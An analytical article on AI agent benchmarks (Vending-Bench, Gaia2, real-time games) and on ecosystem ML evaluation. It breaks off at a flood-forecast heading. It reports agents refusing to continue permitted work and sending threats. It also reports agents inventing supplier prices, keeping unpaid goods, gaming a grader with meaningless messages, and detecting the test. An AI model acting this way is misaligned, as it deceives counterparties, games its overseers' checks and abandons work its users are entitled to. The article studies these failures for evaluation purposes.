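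Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the human on average, but only three of its five runs ended with more than the starting $500. Given the mean and the minimum, those three must have averaged about $3,400, and the standard deviation across all five must have been at least $1,400, or 64% of the mean. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within days, without any sales. The fifth must have ended with between $859 and $955, which beats the human, so the model's mean of $572 is not representative of either the failed runs or the successful one.

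The human baseline comes from only one person, who played once for five hours. That run covered 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than the models, but their evidence is the player's own opinion that bankruptcy would be very unlikely.

### An order that had not arrived yet

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong like this:

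1. The agent ordered goods, then assumed that they had arrived when they were still on their way.
2. It told the second agent to fill the machine. The second agent reported errors, because the goods weren't in storage.
3. Instead of waiting, the agent treated the errors as a system failure. It also misremembered the rules and thought that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business had closed.
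4. The simulation went on charging $2 a day. The agent reported the charges to the FBI as cybercrime.
5. At message 391 it refused to continue, although by its own count it still had $476. It rejected every automatic reminder to go on, and the run ended at message 1,076.

Most of the other collapses began with the same mistake. Agents tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, although the goods might come later that day. In its worst run, o3-mini then began typing out the name of the tool that ends the day instead of calling it, and made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and sent the supplier daily legal threats, eventually with a deadline of one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, but hundreds of messages later noticed that the delivery email was newer than its failed attempt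 to restock, and started selling again.

The simulation gives a delivery date without a time, as happens with real deliveries, and an agent only had to wait for the second email or check again in the afternoon. A critic could still call the missing time a trap, and that objection matters for reading the scores. If one recurring detail triggers most collapses, a simple reminder in the agent's software might prevent many of them, which would raise the mean sharply without any change in the model.

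### Was a full context window the cause?

A language model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. In most of these tests, the agent saw the last 30,000 tokens of its history and had to keep anything older in its notes. Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when this window filled up. Across nine models, the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled.

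The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose row seems to come from a single run, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that a full window causes collapse, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day both fills its window later and collapses later.

Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory size directly by giving GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. Running out of room is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, though longer inputs may still do some harm. Notes didn't obviously help either. Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never looked any of them up.

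### Vending-Bench 2: higher means, smaller relative spread

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year of 3,000 to 6,000 messages and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

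| Model | Mean balance | Published ± | ± as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $373 | 5% |

*Ranks 1 to 5 and 10 on the September 2026 leaderboard, five runs per model.*

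Andon Labs doesn't define the ± figure. If it is the standard deviation between runs, the ten leading models vary by 5% to 19% of their means. If it is the standard error of the mean, the standard deviations are √5 times as large, or 11% to 42%. Both ranges are below 64%, the lowest possible value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the best models have become steadier relative to their means. The spread in dollars may not have shrunk. The two benchmarks also differ in length, scoring and tools, which may explain some of the improvement.

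Among the ten models on the current list, a higher mean doesn't imply a smaller relative spread. Claude Opus 5 ranks second by mean but has the largest relative spread, while GPT-5.6 Terra ranks tenth and has the smallest.

In 2025, every model used its tools less as the run went on. The leaders now use them at a constant rate throughout the simulated year, and Andon Labs attributes their scores partly to this and partly to finding good purchase prices. For the top models, the benchmark therefore measures bargaining as much as staying on track. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result, so models have room to improve at both.

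### Detecting a breakdown from the tool calls

Vending-Bench tests one long job, while *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compares many tasks of different lengths. It groups tasks by how long a person would need to complete them, as in METR's work. The 396 tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs.

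The framework's first measure, the reliability decay curve, plots pass^k against task length. The main results are mean success rates, though, not pass^k:

| Human working time | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Scores that gave partial credit for completed subtasks fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, so the time a person needs is a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong. No run could exceed 70 steps, a small fraction of a Vending-Bench run.

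Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would with a constant error rate per step. They predict success on the 30–120 minute tasks by raising the short-task success rate to the fourth power, which assumes that these tasks are four times as long as the short ones. Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted (22% instead of 33%), but DeepSeek V3 did better (85% instead of 74%).

A second measure divides the variance of results on long tasks by the variance on short ones. This ratio is 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models and at most 1.3 for the rest, and Khanal and colleagues call a high ratio a sign of capability. Most of the difference between the two groups follows from the formula for the variance of a yes/no result, p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. The variance more than doubles when a model's success rate drops from 93% to 83%, but falls when the rate drops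 from 18% to 5%.

The breakdown detector looks at the last five tool calls. If p is the share of those calls that went to a given tool, the entropy of the window is the sum over all tools

H = −Σ p × log2(p)

Entropy is zero when all five calls use the same tool and rises as the calls spread over more tools. The detector reports a "meltdown" when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

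| Five consecutive calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, 3 + 2 | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, 2 + 2 + 1 | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five tools | 2.32 | Yes |

An agent therefore has to use at least four different tools in five calls to trigger the alarm. An agent that keeps repeating the same call scores zero, and the agents that refused to work or typed out tool names instead of calling the tools would have produced no calls to measure. A healthy agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web, runs a command and writes its answer gets the maximum score. The test software also stopped any run that made the same call three times within six steps, so it cut short many of the loops that a detector should find.

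On the longest tasks, the detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, compared with 4% or less for the other eight models. Those two models also earned the most partial credit on these tasks. Khanal and colleagues think that strong models break down more often because they try more ambitious strategies. A simpler explanation is that strong models use more kinds of tools on long tasks, and the detector wrongly flags this variety as a breakdown. To test which explanation is right, people would have to label runs as breakdowns or not, but Khanal and colleagues leave measuring the detector's precision and recall to future work. For a business like the vending machine, an evaluator could instead count the days on which the agent had money but neither sold nor ordered anything.

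The study supports the doubts about note-taking. One of the two scaffolds let the model save notes and showed it those notes at every step. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, the notes did not improve any model's partial-credit score, and Kimi K2.5's score fell by 0.14.

### Five expensive runs in an artificial market

If a model completes five runs without a collapse, its true collapse rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a collapse. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a year of the simulation costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so 59 runs would cost about $48,000 with Astra or $6,100 with Sol.

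Having few runs also makes it hard to compare means. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 over six runs. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,950 less than the older Opus 5. If both Claude models have a standard deviation of $2,094, the gap between them is only about one and a half standard errors, so chance could easily explain it.

Because the score has no upper limit, one lucky run can decide a ranking. An agent that makes $1,000 four times and $50,000 once has a mean of $10,800, so it ranks above an agent that makes $9,000 every time. The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard offers the geometric mean as an alternative, which is about $2,200 for the first agent and $9,000 for the second. But a single balance of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however well the other runs went. Publishing the worst run next to the mean, as the 2025 paper did, would be more useful to someone who plans to run one business.

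Models can also recognize the simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November 2026. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that it recalled the sales formula from the original paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and knowing the formula evidently wasn't enough for a high rank. When a model doubts that its customers are real, its behavior doesn't show how it would treat real ones.

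The final balance doesn't show how the agent made its money. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 made up a previous supplier's prices to bargain with a new one, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Real suppliers might sue or stop delivering, so the same conduct could cost money outside the simulation.

Vending-Bench also gives the agent a working business idea and customers it doesn't have to find. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models get neither and have to start businesses in the real world. The 15 ventures on its page had made 12 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503.

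## Gaia2: tasks where a late answer is a wrong answer

Each action in Vending-Bench takes a set amount of simulated time, so an agent loses no sales by thinking longer before it acts. Most agent benchmarks also ignore thinking time. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta, points out that τ-bench and SWE-bench pause the environment while the agent works. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that pausing works well for coding, where nothing changes while the model thinks. It is unrealistic for an assistant that handles messages, because a friend may cancel dinner while the model is still deciding which restaurant to book.

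### A phone whose clock keeps running

Meta built Gaia2 as a successor to GAIA, one of the two benchmarks in the Princeton tests. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, calendar, shopping and taxi booking. The agent operates the apps through 101 software tools.

The clock runs from the moment the user gives an instruction until the agent reports back. Meanwhile, people reply to messages and cancel rides whether or not the agent is ready. New emails and messages trigger notifications, but the agent sees these only at the start of its next step. It can look up the time and wait for a set period or for the next notification. The simulation skips ahead during these waits, so testing takes less time than the scenario would in reality.

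Gaia2 has 800 scenarios in five categories, and two further categories add complications to a subset of these scenarios. In one scenario from the Time category, the user is meeting colleagues today, and the agent has to ask them who will order the taxi. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent has to order one itself. Other Time scenarios require the agent to act every 30 seconds, or as soon as an item comes into stock. No Time scenario lasts longer than five minutes.

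### How the grader checks timing

Human annotators write down the smallest set of actions that solves each scenario, and which of them depend on others. They list only actions that change something, such as sending an email, so the agent can read as much as it likes. A program then grades the run:

1. It counts how often the agent used each tool that changes something. The counts must match the annotators' list, so a single extra email fails the run.
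2. It goes through the required actions in order of dependency and looks for a matching action by the agent. Details such as the recipient must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the text of a message is equivalent.
3. It checks that the agent had already done everything the action depends on.
4. If the action has a set delay of more than one second, the agent must act no more than 5 seconds early and 25 seconds late.
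5. The run succeeds only if every required action has a match.

The program measures the delay from the agent's own earlier action. If the agent messages a colleague at 10:00:40, it has to order the taxi between 10:03:35 and 10:04:05. For actions that should happen immediately after an event, annotators set a delay of 2 seconds, so the agent has at most 27 seconds to react.

One late action fails the whole run, so scenarios that require many timed actions are hard. If an agent has to send ten messages and has a 95% chance of sending each one on time, it completes the scenario about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The score also doesn't distinguish an agent that acts one second too late from one that never acts.

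Froger and colleagues found that the program's verdicts matched human labels on 98% of 450 runs. A language model that received all the rules at once and judged the whole run agreed with people only 72% of the time. But when they used the program to train an agent, the agent learned to send messages full of meaningless code that the program's judging model accepted as correct answers. They added a check on message style to stop this.

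### The leading model fails every Time scenario

GPT-5 with its reasoning effort set to "high", which makes it think longest, has the best overall score.

| Category | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps | 79.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 |
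| Ambiguity | Notice unclear or impossible requests | 51.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Adaptability | Change the plan after a reply or cancellation | 40.4 | 42.1 | 17.5 |
| Time | Act at the right moment | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools and irrelevant events | 35.4 | 31.2 | 20.4 |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents instead of apps | 17.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| Overall | | 42.1 | 37.8 | 25.8 |

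*Mean scores in percent, from Froger and colleagues.*

The overall score is the average of the seven categories, so failing every Time scenario lowers a model's score by at most 14 points. A reader who sees only GPT-5's overall score of 42.1% can't tell that it never met the timing requirements.

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* lists Time scores for 16 models and settings:

| Model | Time | Execution |
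|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 8.5 | 62.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 5.2 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 2.3 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus | 1.9 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.7 | 39.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.2 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.8 | 34.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (high) | 0.6 | 17.9 |
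| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.0 | 69.2 |
| Grok-4 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.0 | 28.1 |

*Mean scores in percent.*

The three GPT-5 rows are the clearest evidence that longer thinking can hurt Time scores. As reasoning effort rises from minimal to high, the Execution score more than doubles, but the Time score drops from 5.2% to zero. Froger and colleagues call this inverse scaling. Claude 4 Sonnet is an exception, doing about as well on Time with extended thinking as without it. The thinking version writes more at each step but needs fewer steps.

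The differences between the top models are too small to rank them. A score of 8.5% over three runs of 160 scenarios is about 41 successes in 480 attempts. The published standard error of 1.3 points treats all 480 attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Slow thinking or poor scheduling?

An agent can miss a deadline because it thinks too slowly or because it plans badly. Suppose an agent takes 40 seconds for every step and has to order a taxi three minutes after sending a message. It could spend 40 seconds deciding to wait, wait for 100 seconds, and then spend 40 seconds placing the order, which would be exactly on time. If it mistimes the order, the fault is in its planning. But if it has to delete an email within 27 seconds of receiving it, good planning doesn't help, because a single step takes 40 seconds.

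Meta ran the Time scenarios in two modes to separate the two faults. In the default mode, the simulation pauses while the model generates its response, then moves the clock forward by the time this took. In "instant" mode, every action takes one second, however long the model takes to respond. GPT-5 (high) rose from last place at 0% in the default mode to 34.4% in instant mode, overtaking Claude 4 Sonnet, which rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 (minimal) gained less because they were already fast.

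Slow thinking thus explains about a third of GPT-5's failures on Time scenarios. In instant mode, GPT-5 still failed 66% of these scenarios, but not all of those failures were due to poor scheduling. Choosing the wrong recipient also fails a run, and GPT-5 failed 31% of Execution scenarios, where timing matters less. Some Time scenarios also require several actions at nearly the same moment, but the standard agent software allows only one tool call per step.

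Froger and colleagues tested whether that software was the main obstacle by letting models make several calls at once. On Time scenarios, this saved GPT-5 (low) an average of 207 seconds, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 8.1% to 9.5%. They conclude that the bottleneck is mainly the models' reasoning and planning, but the large gains in instant mode suggest that speed still matters a great deal. Saving minutes over a whole run doesn't help if the one response due within 27 seconds still takes 40.

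Unreliable tools make deadlines harder to meet, because the agent has to generate another response after each failed call. In the Noise category, each call fails with probability 0.1, so an agent that needs eight calls has a 57% chance of at least one failure. Claude 4 Sonnet's score on a mixed subset of scenarios fell from 31.2% without noise to 8.1% at the highest noise level. The results don't show how many of the extra failures were due to lateness.

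### How the deadline changes the ranking

Suppose an agent has two minutes to answer a request and can choose between two methods. The fast method takes 10 to 40 seconds and is right 70% of the time. The slow method is right 95% of the time but takes anywhere from 60 to 180 seconds, with all times in that range equally likely. If accuracy doesn't depend on how long the method takes, then

probability of success = accuracy × probability of finishing before the deadline

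The slow method finishes within two minutes half the time, so its probability of success is 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%.

| Deadline | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 70% | 47.5% |
| 2.5 minutes | 70% | 71% |
| 3 minutes | 70% | 95% |
| None | 70% | 95% |

The slow method ranks higher only when the deadline is longer than about 2 minutes 28 seconds. A benchmark that pauses the world while the system works would show only the last row, so a reader with a one-minute deadline who relied on it would still choose the slow method.

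An agent that runs both methods at once does better than with either alone. It uses the slow answer if it is ready by the two-minute deadline and the fast answer otherwise, so it succeeds 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5% of the time. In practice, the gain may be smaller, because hard requests tend to take longer and the slow method would miss the deadline on those. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested an agent that combines quick reactions with longer planning in three games. It consistently beat agents that used only one of the two as the games got harder and the time shorter.

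### Newer models and real-time games

Published Gaia2 results give little evidence of whether newer models meet deadlines. In June 2026, the newest entry on Meta's leaderboard was from September 2025. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model that runs on consumer hardware, gives the model's overall Gaia2 score as 43.3%. That is close to GPT-5's 42.1%, but the test set-ups differ and the report has no separate Time score. Scores may also rise because developers can train on the benchmark, as in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026).

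*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) provides more recent evidence from 100 small games, each with a real-time version and a version without time pressure. GPT-6 Astra, at a very high reasoning setting, solved 66.0% of the games without time pressure and 9.0% in real time.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also changed only the timing. Its benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Snake and Tetris, and scores progress from 0 to 100. The paper compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which picks from a list of choices in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the game paused for each response, but averaged 1.5 points to Jev's 13.5 when the game kept running.

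Pan and colleagues distinguish latency from the age of an action. Latency is the time until the response arrives, while age is the time from when the agent last observed the game until the action takes effect. Age can be longer than latency because a response may have to wait for the game's next step. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model observed the game. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it had already moved down a row and the turn killed it.

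Speed alone isn't enough, though. Several models in RealtimeBench answered faster than Jev and scored under 5, and none averaged more than 16.6. *LOLPlay* (2026), a test in the game League of Legends, found the same pattern:

| Model | Seconds per response | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 16.7 | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 7.5 | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low effort | 2.8 | 5.6% |

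GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks when it thought less. The much faster DeepSeek model mostly used up its allowed responses on ineffective actions. The percentages would fit a test of only 36 tasks, in which case Astra's gain is three tasks.

A slow model can also do its work before the game starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol analyze Jev's failures between games and write instructions for Jev. After two rounds, Jev's average rose from 13.5 to 24.2, without any help during play.

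### Does latency belong to the model?

A critic could say that these tests measure computer chips and server traffic as much as models. The same model answers faster on better hardware, and a company can change how fast it runs overnight without changing the model itself. GPT-5's score of zero may therefore reflect OpenAI's service in September 2025 more than the model.

Meta accepts part of this objection. *ARE* argues that an evaluation should count the model's generation speed but not server failures, and the default mode leaves out time lost to repeated server errors. Scores were lower when Meta ran tests in real time, largely because model providers limited how many requests Meta could send. Meta excluded these results because nobody could reproduce them.

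But users experience the whole system. Someone whose taxi comes too late doesn't care whether the model thought for too long or the server was busy. The amount of text the model writes also affects the delay. If it writes 3,000 tokens before acting, at 100 tokens per second, it takes 30 seconds to act. Hardware that is twice as fast would cut this to 15 seconds, and so would a model that needs only 1,500 tokens.

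Both sides are right about different uses of a score. A company choosing an assistant needs the score that includes generation time, along with the provider and the test date. Researchers comparing models need the instant score and the number of tokens per action. Gaia2 pauses its clock while a model generates and then adds the measured generation time, so an evaluator could also rerun the test with that time halved or divided by ten. This would show how much faster the service must be for GPT-5's better decisions to outweigh its slowness. *System1-Arena* (2026), a test of quick decisions, already has a mode that feeds each model's measured latency into the simulation.

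Meta limited Time scenarios to five minutes to make them easier to write and grade. The limit concentrates the test on short deadlines, where 30 seconds of thinking can decide the result. A model that fails all of these scenarios may still send a reminder on time tomorrow morning, because it can finish thinking long before the reminder is due.

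## Ecosystem and river models: worst sites, time scales and delayed effects

Machine-learning models of ecosystems and rivers can have a low average error and still fail at the hottest sites, forecast a flood for the wrong day, or miss delayed effects. These effects can last much longer than Gaia2's timed scenarios, which run for at most five minutes. A forest, for example, may still be recovering from a drought a year later.

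### Predicting where nobody measures

Flux towers measure how much carbon dioxide and water vapour pass between the land and the air. They are sparse outside Europe and North America, so researchers train models on tower data to estimate the exchange elsewhere. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this task, built from hourly measurements at 207 towers between 2015 and 2022.

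For each hour, a model receives 13 inputs that are available worldwide, such as air temperature, vegetation type and satellite measures of greenness. It has to predict one of three quantities. Evapotranspiration is the water that evaporates from soil, wet surfaces and plants. Gross primary productivity is the carbon that plants take up through photosynthesis. Net ecosystem exchange is the carbon that the whole ecosystem gains or loses, including what plants and soil release. There are three tests:

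- **Later years:** train on 2015–2018 and predict 2019–2022 at the same sites.
- **New sites:** predict 40 randomly chosen sites after training on the others.
- **Hotter sites:** predict the 40 sites with the highest average temperature after training on the others.

A test can be hard because its inputs differ from those in training, or because the same inputs correspond to a different result, for example where the soil is shallower. To isolate the second cause, Fries and colleagues gave more weight to test hours whose inputs resembled the training data, then measured how much the error still rose. The error for evapotranspiration rose by 14% in later years, 8% at new sites and 21% at hotter sites. The inputs hardly changed in later years, so the same weather can correspond to different evapotranspiration even at a familiar site.

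### The worst tenth of sites

Fries and colleagues calculate a separate RMSE for each test site, or for each site and year in the later-years test, and report the median and 90th percentile of these errors. They tried seven standard methods as baselines, six of which appear in the table. XGBoost combines many decision trees and already produces widely used global estimates. CORAL and Group DRO are variants of an ordinary neural network designed to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

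| Method | Later years | New sites | Hotter sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Neural network | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| CORAL | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Group DRO | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Linear regression | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Constant forecast | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11 |

*Median hourly error for evapotranspiration, in hundredths of a millimetre per hour, from Fries and colleagues.*

The best baseline's error rises from 3.9 on the easiest test to 4.7 at new sites and 5.6 at hotter sites. Part of the increase at hotter sites probably comes from evaporation varying more there, because the constant forecast also gets worse. The best baseline's error is about half the constant forecast's at both new and hotter sites, so by this comparison a typical hot site is hardly more difficult than any other new site.

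The first four methods are nearly tied in the first two columns. The next table shows their errors at hotter sites, calculated for single hours and for longer periods.

| Method | Hourly | Weekly | Seasonal | Site mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.6 / 8.4 | 2.5 / 4.4 | 1.9 / 3.4 | 1.1 / 3.1 |
| Neural network | 5.8 / 9.0 | 2.7 / 4.0 | 2.2 / 3.2 | 0.95 / 2.8 |
| CORAL | 5.7 / 9.0 | 2.5 / 3.9 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 0.94 / 2.7 |
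| Group DRO | 6.5 / 10 | 3.0 / 7.3 | 2.2 / 7.0 | 1.7 / 5.7 |
| Linear regression | 7.5 / 10 | 3.1 / 4.8 | 2.5 / 4.3 | 1.5 / 3.8 |
| Constant forecast | 11 / 16 | 5.3 / 6.6 | 5.1 / 6.0 | 3.0 / 5.4 |

*Median / 90th percentile of site errors for evapotranspiration at hotter sites, in the same units. "Seasonal" compares the average for each day of the year, and "site mean" the long-term average.*

Group DRO's median weekly error is only slightly larger than the neural network's (3.0 compared with 2.7), but its 90th percentile is almost twice as large (7.3 compared with 4.0). On the three longer scales, its 90th percentile is larger than even the constant forecast's. Group DRO gives extra weight during training to the groups with the largest errors, which was intended to have the opposite effect. The hardest sites in training were evidently a poor guide to the hardest sites in a hotter climate.

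With 40 test sites, the 90th percentile depends on about four of them. If the sites were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for that percentile would run from roughly the ninth-worst site to the worst. Group DRO's failure is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between 3.9 and 4.0 is not. Fries and colleagues also fixed the random seed, so the tables don't show how much a second training run would change the results. This matters for MMD, the seventh method, because its median errors for evapotranspiration in later years are almost identical to the constant forecast's on every time scale. That suggests this training run failed, though for photosynthesis MMD had the best median results overall.

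For net carbon exchange, the best methods perform almost equally well. At hotter sites, XGBoost, the neural network, CORAL and MMD all have a median hourly error of 2.9 and a 90th percentile of 4.8 or 4.9. Fries and colleagues attribute this to processes that the inputs don't capture, in which case a better method couldn't make up for the missing information.

### Errors that cancel and errors that last

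Suppose two models have an hourly RMSE of 5. The first model's errors are random and independent from hour to hour. The second model is 3 too high on average and also has independent random errors of 4, which gives the same RMSE because 3² + 4² = 5². Averaging over the 168 hours of a week shrinks the random errors by a factor of √168, or about 13. The RMSE of the weekly averages is therefore 0.4 for the first model and still 3.0 for the second.

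The best model can thus depend on the time scale. At the 90th percentile for hotter sites, XGBoost has the smallest hourly error, but CORAL does better on weekly averages and site means. A hydrologist estimating how much water a region loses in a year needs the site mean. Group DRO's 90th-percentile error in the site mean is 5.7, which corresponds to roughly 500 mm of water a year, compared with 240 mm for CORAL.

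All the methods did badly at predicting how one year differs from the next. At new sites, the 90th percentile of this error was 0.84 to 0.94 for the trained methods and 0.92 for the constant forecast, which predicts no difference between years. In the later-years test, linear regression did best (0.76), and XGBoost (0.86) did worse than the constant forecast (0.82). Those figures are noisy because each site has at most four test years. Still, a model that can't predict which years will be unusual is of little use for studying droughts.

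### After a drought

When rain returns after a drought, the deeper soil may stay dry for months. Trees may have lost leaves or used up their reserves, and the vessels that carry their water may be damaged. *Re-Appearing Legacy Effect in Timing of Autumnal Leaf Senescence* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with young beeches, buds opened more slowly in the year after a drought, and most slowly after a severe summer drought.

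Two weeks with the same weather can have different rates of photosynthesis if only one of them follows a drought. A model that uses only current weather has to make the same prediction for both weeks. If it is trained on squared error, that prediction will be the average of the two rates.

This mistake can be almost invisible in an overall score. Researchers often use the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

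NSE = 1 − MSE / variance of the observations

A perfect model has an NSE of 1, and a constant forecast of the observed mean has an NSE of 0. Suppose a forest's daily carbon uptake averages 100 units in normal years, with a standard deviation of 60 due to the seasons. In one year out of ten, the year after a drought, uptake is 10 units lower every day. A model that ignores this after-effect but predicts everything else perfectly has an MSE of 10. The variance is about 3,600, so the NSE is 0.997. But if the drought caused the only difference between years, the model explains none of the year-to-year variation, and its NSE for yearly deviations from the mean is 0.

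Drought after-effects are common at individual sites. *Widespread but Divergent Drought Legacy Effects on Gross Primary Productivity Across Biomes* used photosynthesis data from 76 flux towers and found after-effects for 26 of 52 droughts. Photosynthesis fell after 19 of these 26 droughts and rose after seven. The after-effects typically lasted up to a year and were about as large as the effects during the drought.

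Liu (2026) puts the direct loss of photosynthesis from drought at about 5.9% a year worldwide, but finds a weaker after-effect that is not statistically significant at that scale. The two results are compatible because gains and losses partly cancel in a global average. If all 26 after-effects (19 losses and 7 gains) were the same size, the average over the 52 droughts would be a net loss of 23% of that size ((19 − 7)/52). Ignoring after-effects may therefore make little difference to a global total, but it can make a forecast for one forest badly wrong.

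### Models with a memory

A model can take past conditions into account if it receives a sequence of measurements. The most common model of this kind is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that carries information forward from one time step to the next. Kraft, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the added value of sequential deep learning*, tested whether taking past conditions into account improves predictions of evapotranspiration. They used about 19 million hourly measurements from 287 sites and tested every model on sites it hadn't trained on.

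They compared two sequence models, an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network, with XGBoost and an ordinary neural network that used only current inputs. The sequence models trained on two-year stretches of data, with the first year as context for the second, so they could in principle learn effects that last a year.

| Inputs and time scale | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weather without rainfall, hourly | 0.73 | 0.70 |
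| With satellite data added, hourly | 0.75–0.76 | 0.74 |
| All inputs, daily departures from the usual season | 0.36–0.38 | 0.32–0.33 |

*Median NSE across sites, from Kraft and colleagues.*

Memory hardly improves predictions of hourly values once the model has satellite data. Most hourly variation comes from the day-night cycle and the seasons, which the model can predict from current inputs. Satellite images also contain some information about the past, since a meadow turns brown after weeks without rain. Memory makes a clearer difference when predicting departures from the usual seasonal pattern, although even the best score of 0.38 leaves most of this variation unexplained.

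Kraft and colleagues also found that XGBoost, when it had only weather data, predicted too much evaporation on sunny days when little water evaporated and too little on sunny days when a lot did. The first group of days was probably dry and the second wet, and XGBoost couldn't distinguish them, so it predicted values in between. The LSTM did better because it could infer from past weather how wet the soil was.

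But all the models predicted unusual years poorly, and the sequence models, which have memory, showed no clear advantage. One obstacle may be the rainfall data, which came from the ERA5 reconstruction and may not match what fell at each tower. Some causes of unusual years, such as logging or insect damage, don't appear in weather data at all.

The benefit of memory also depends on whether the model has to extrapolate to later periods or to new places. *AgroFlux* (2026) compared six deep-learning models on data from two farmland simulators, DayCent and Ecosys. An LSTM gave the best predictions for later periods in five of six cases, while models based on attention, which weigh all the time steps in a sequence at once, were particularly good at predictions for new places.

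None of these scores isolates the after-effects of drought, because departures from the usual seasonal pattern also include ordinary warm and cool spells. An evaluator could compare models with and without memory on only the year after each drought. This wouldn't create the forecaster's dilemma described for weather records, because the months are selected by a drought that has already happened, not by the outcome the model has to predict.

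### A flood forecast one day late

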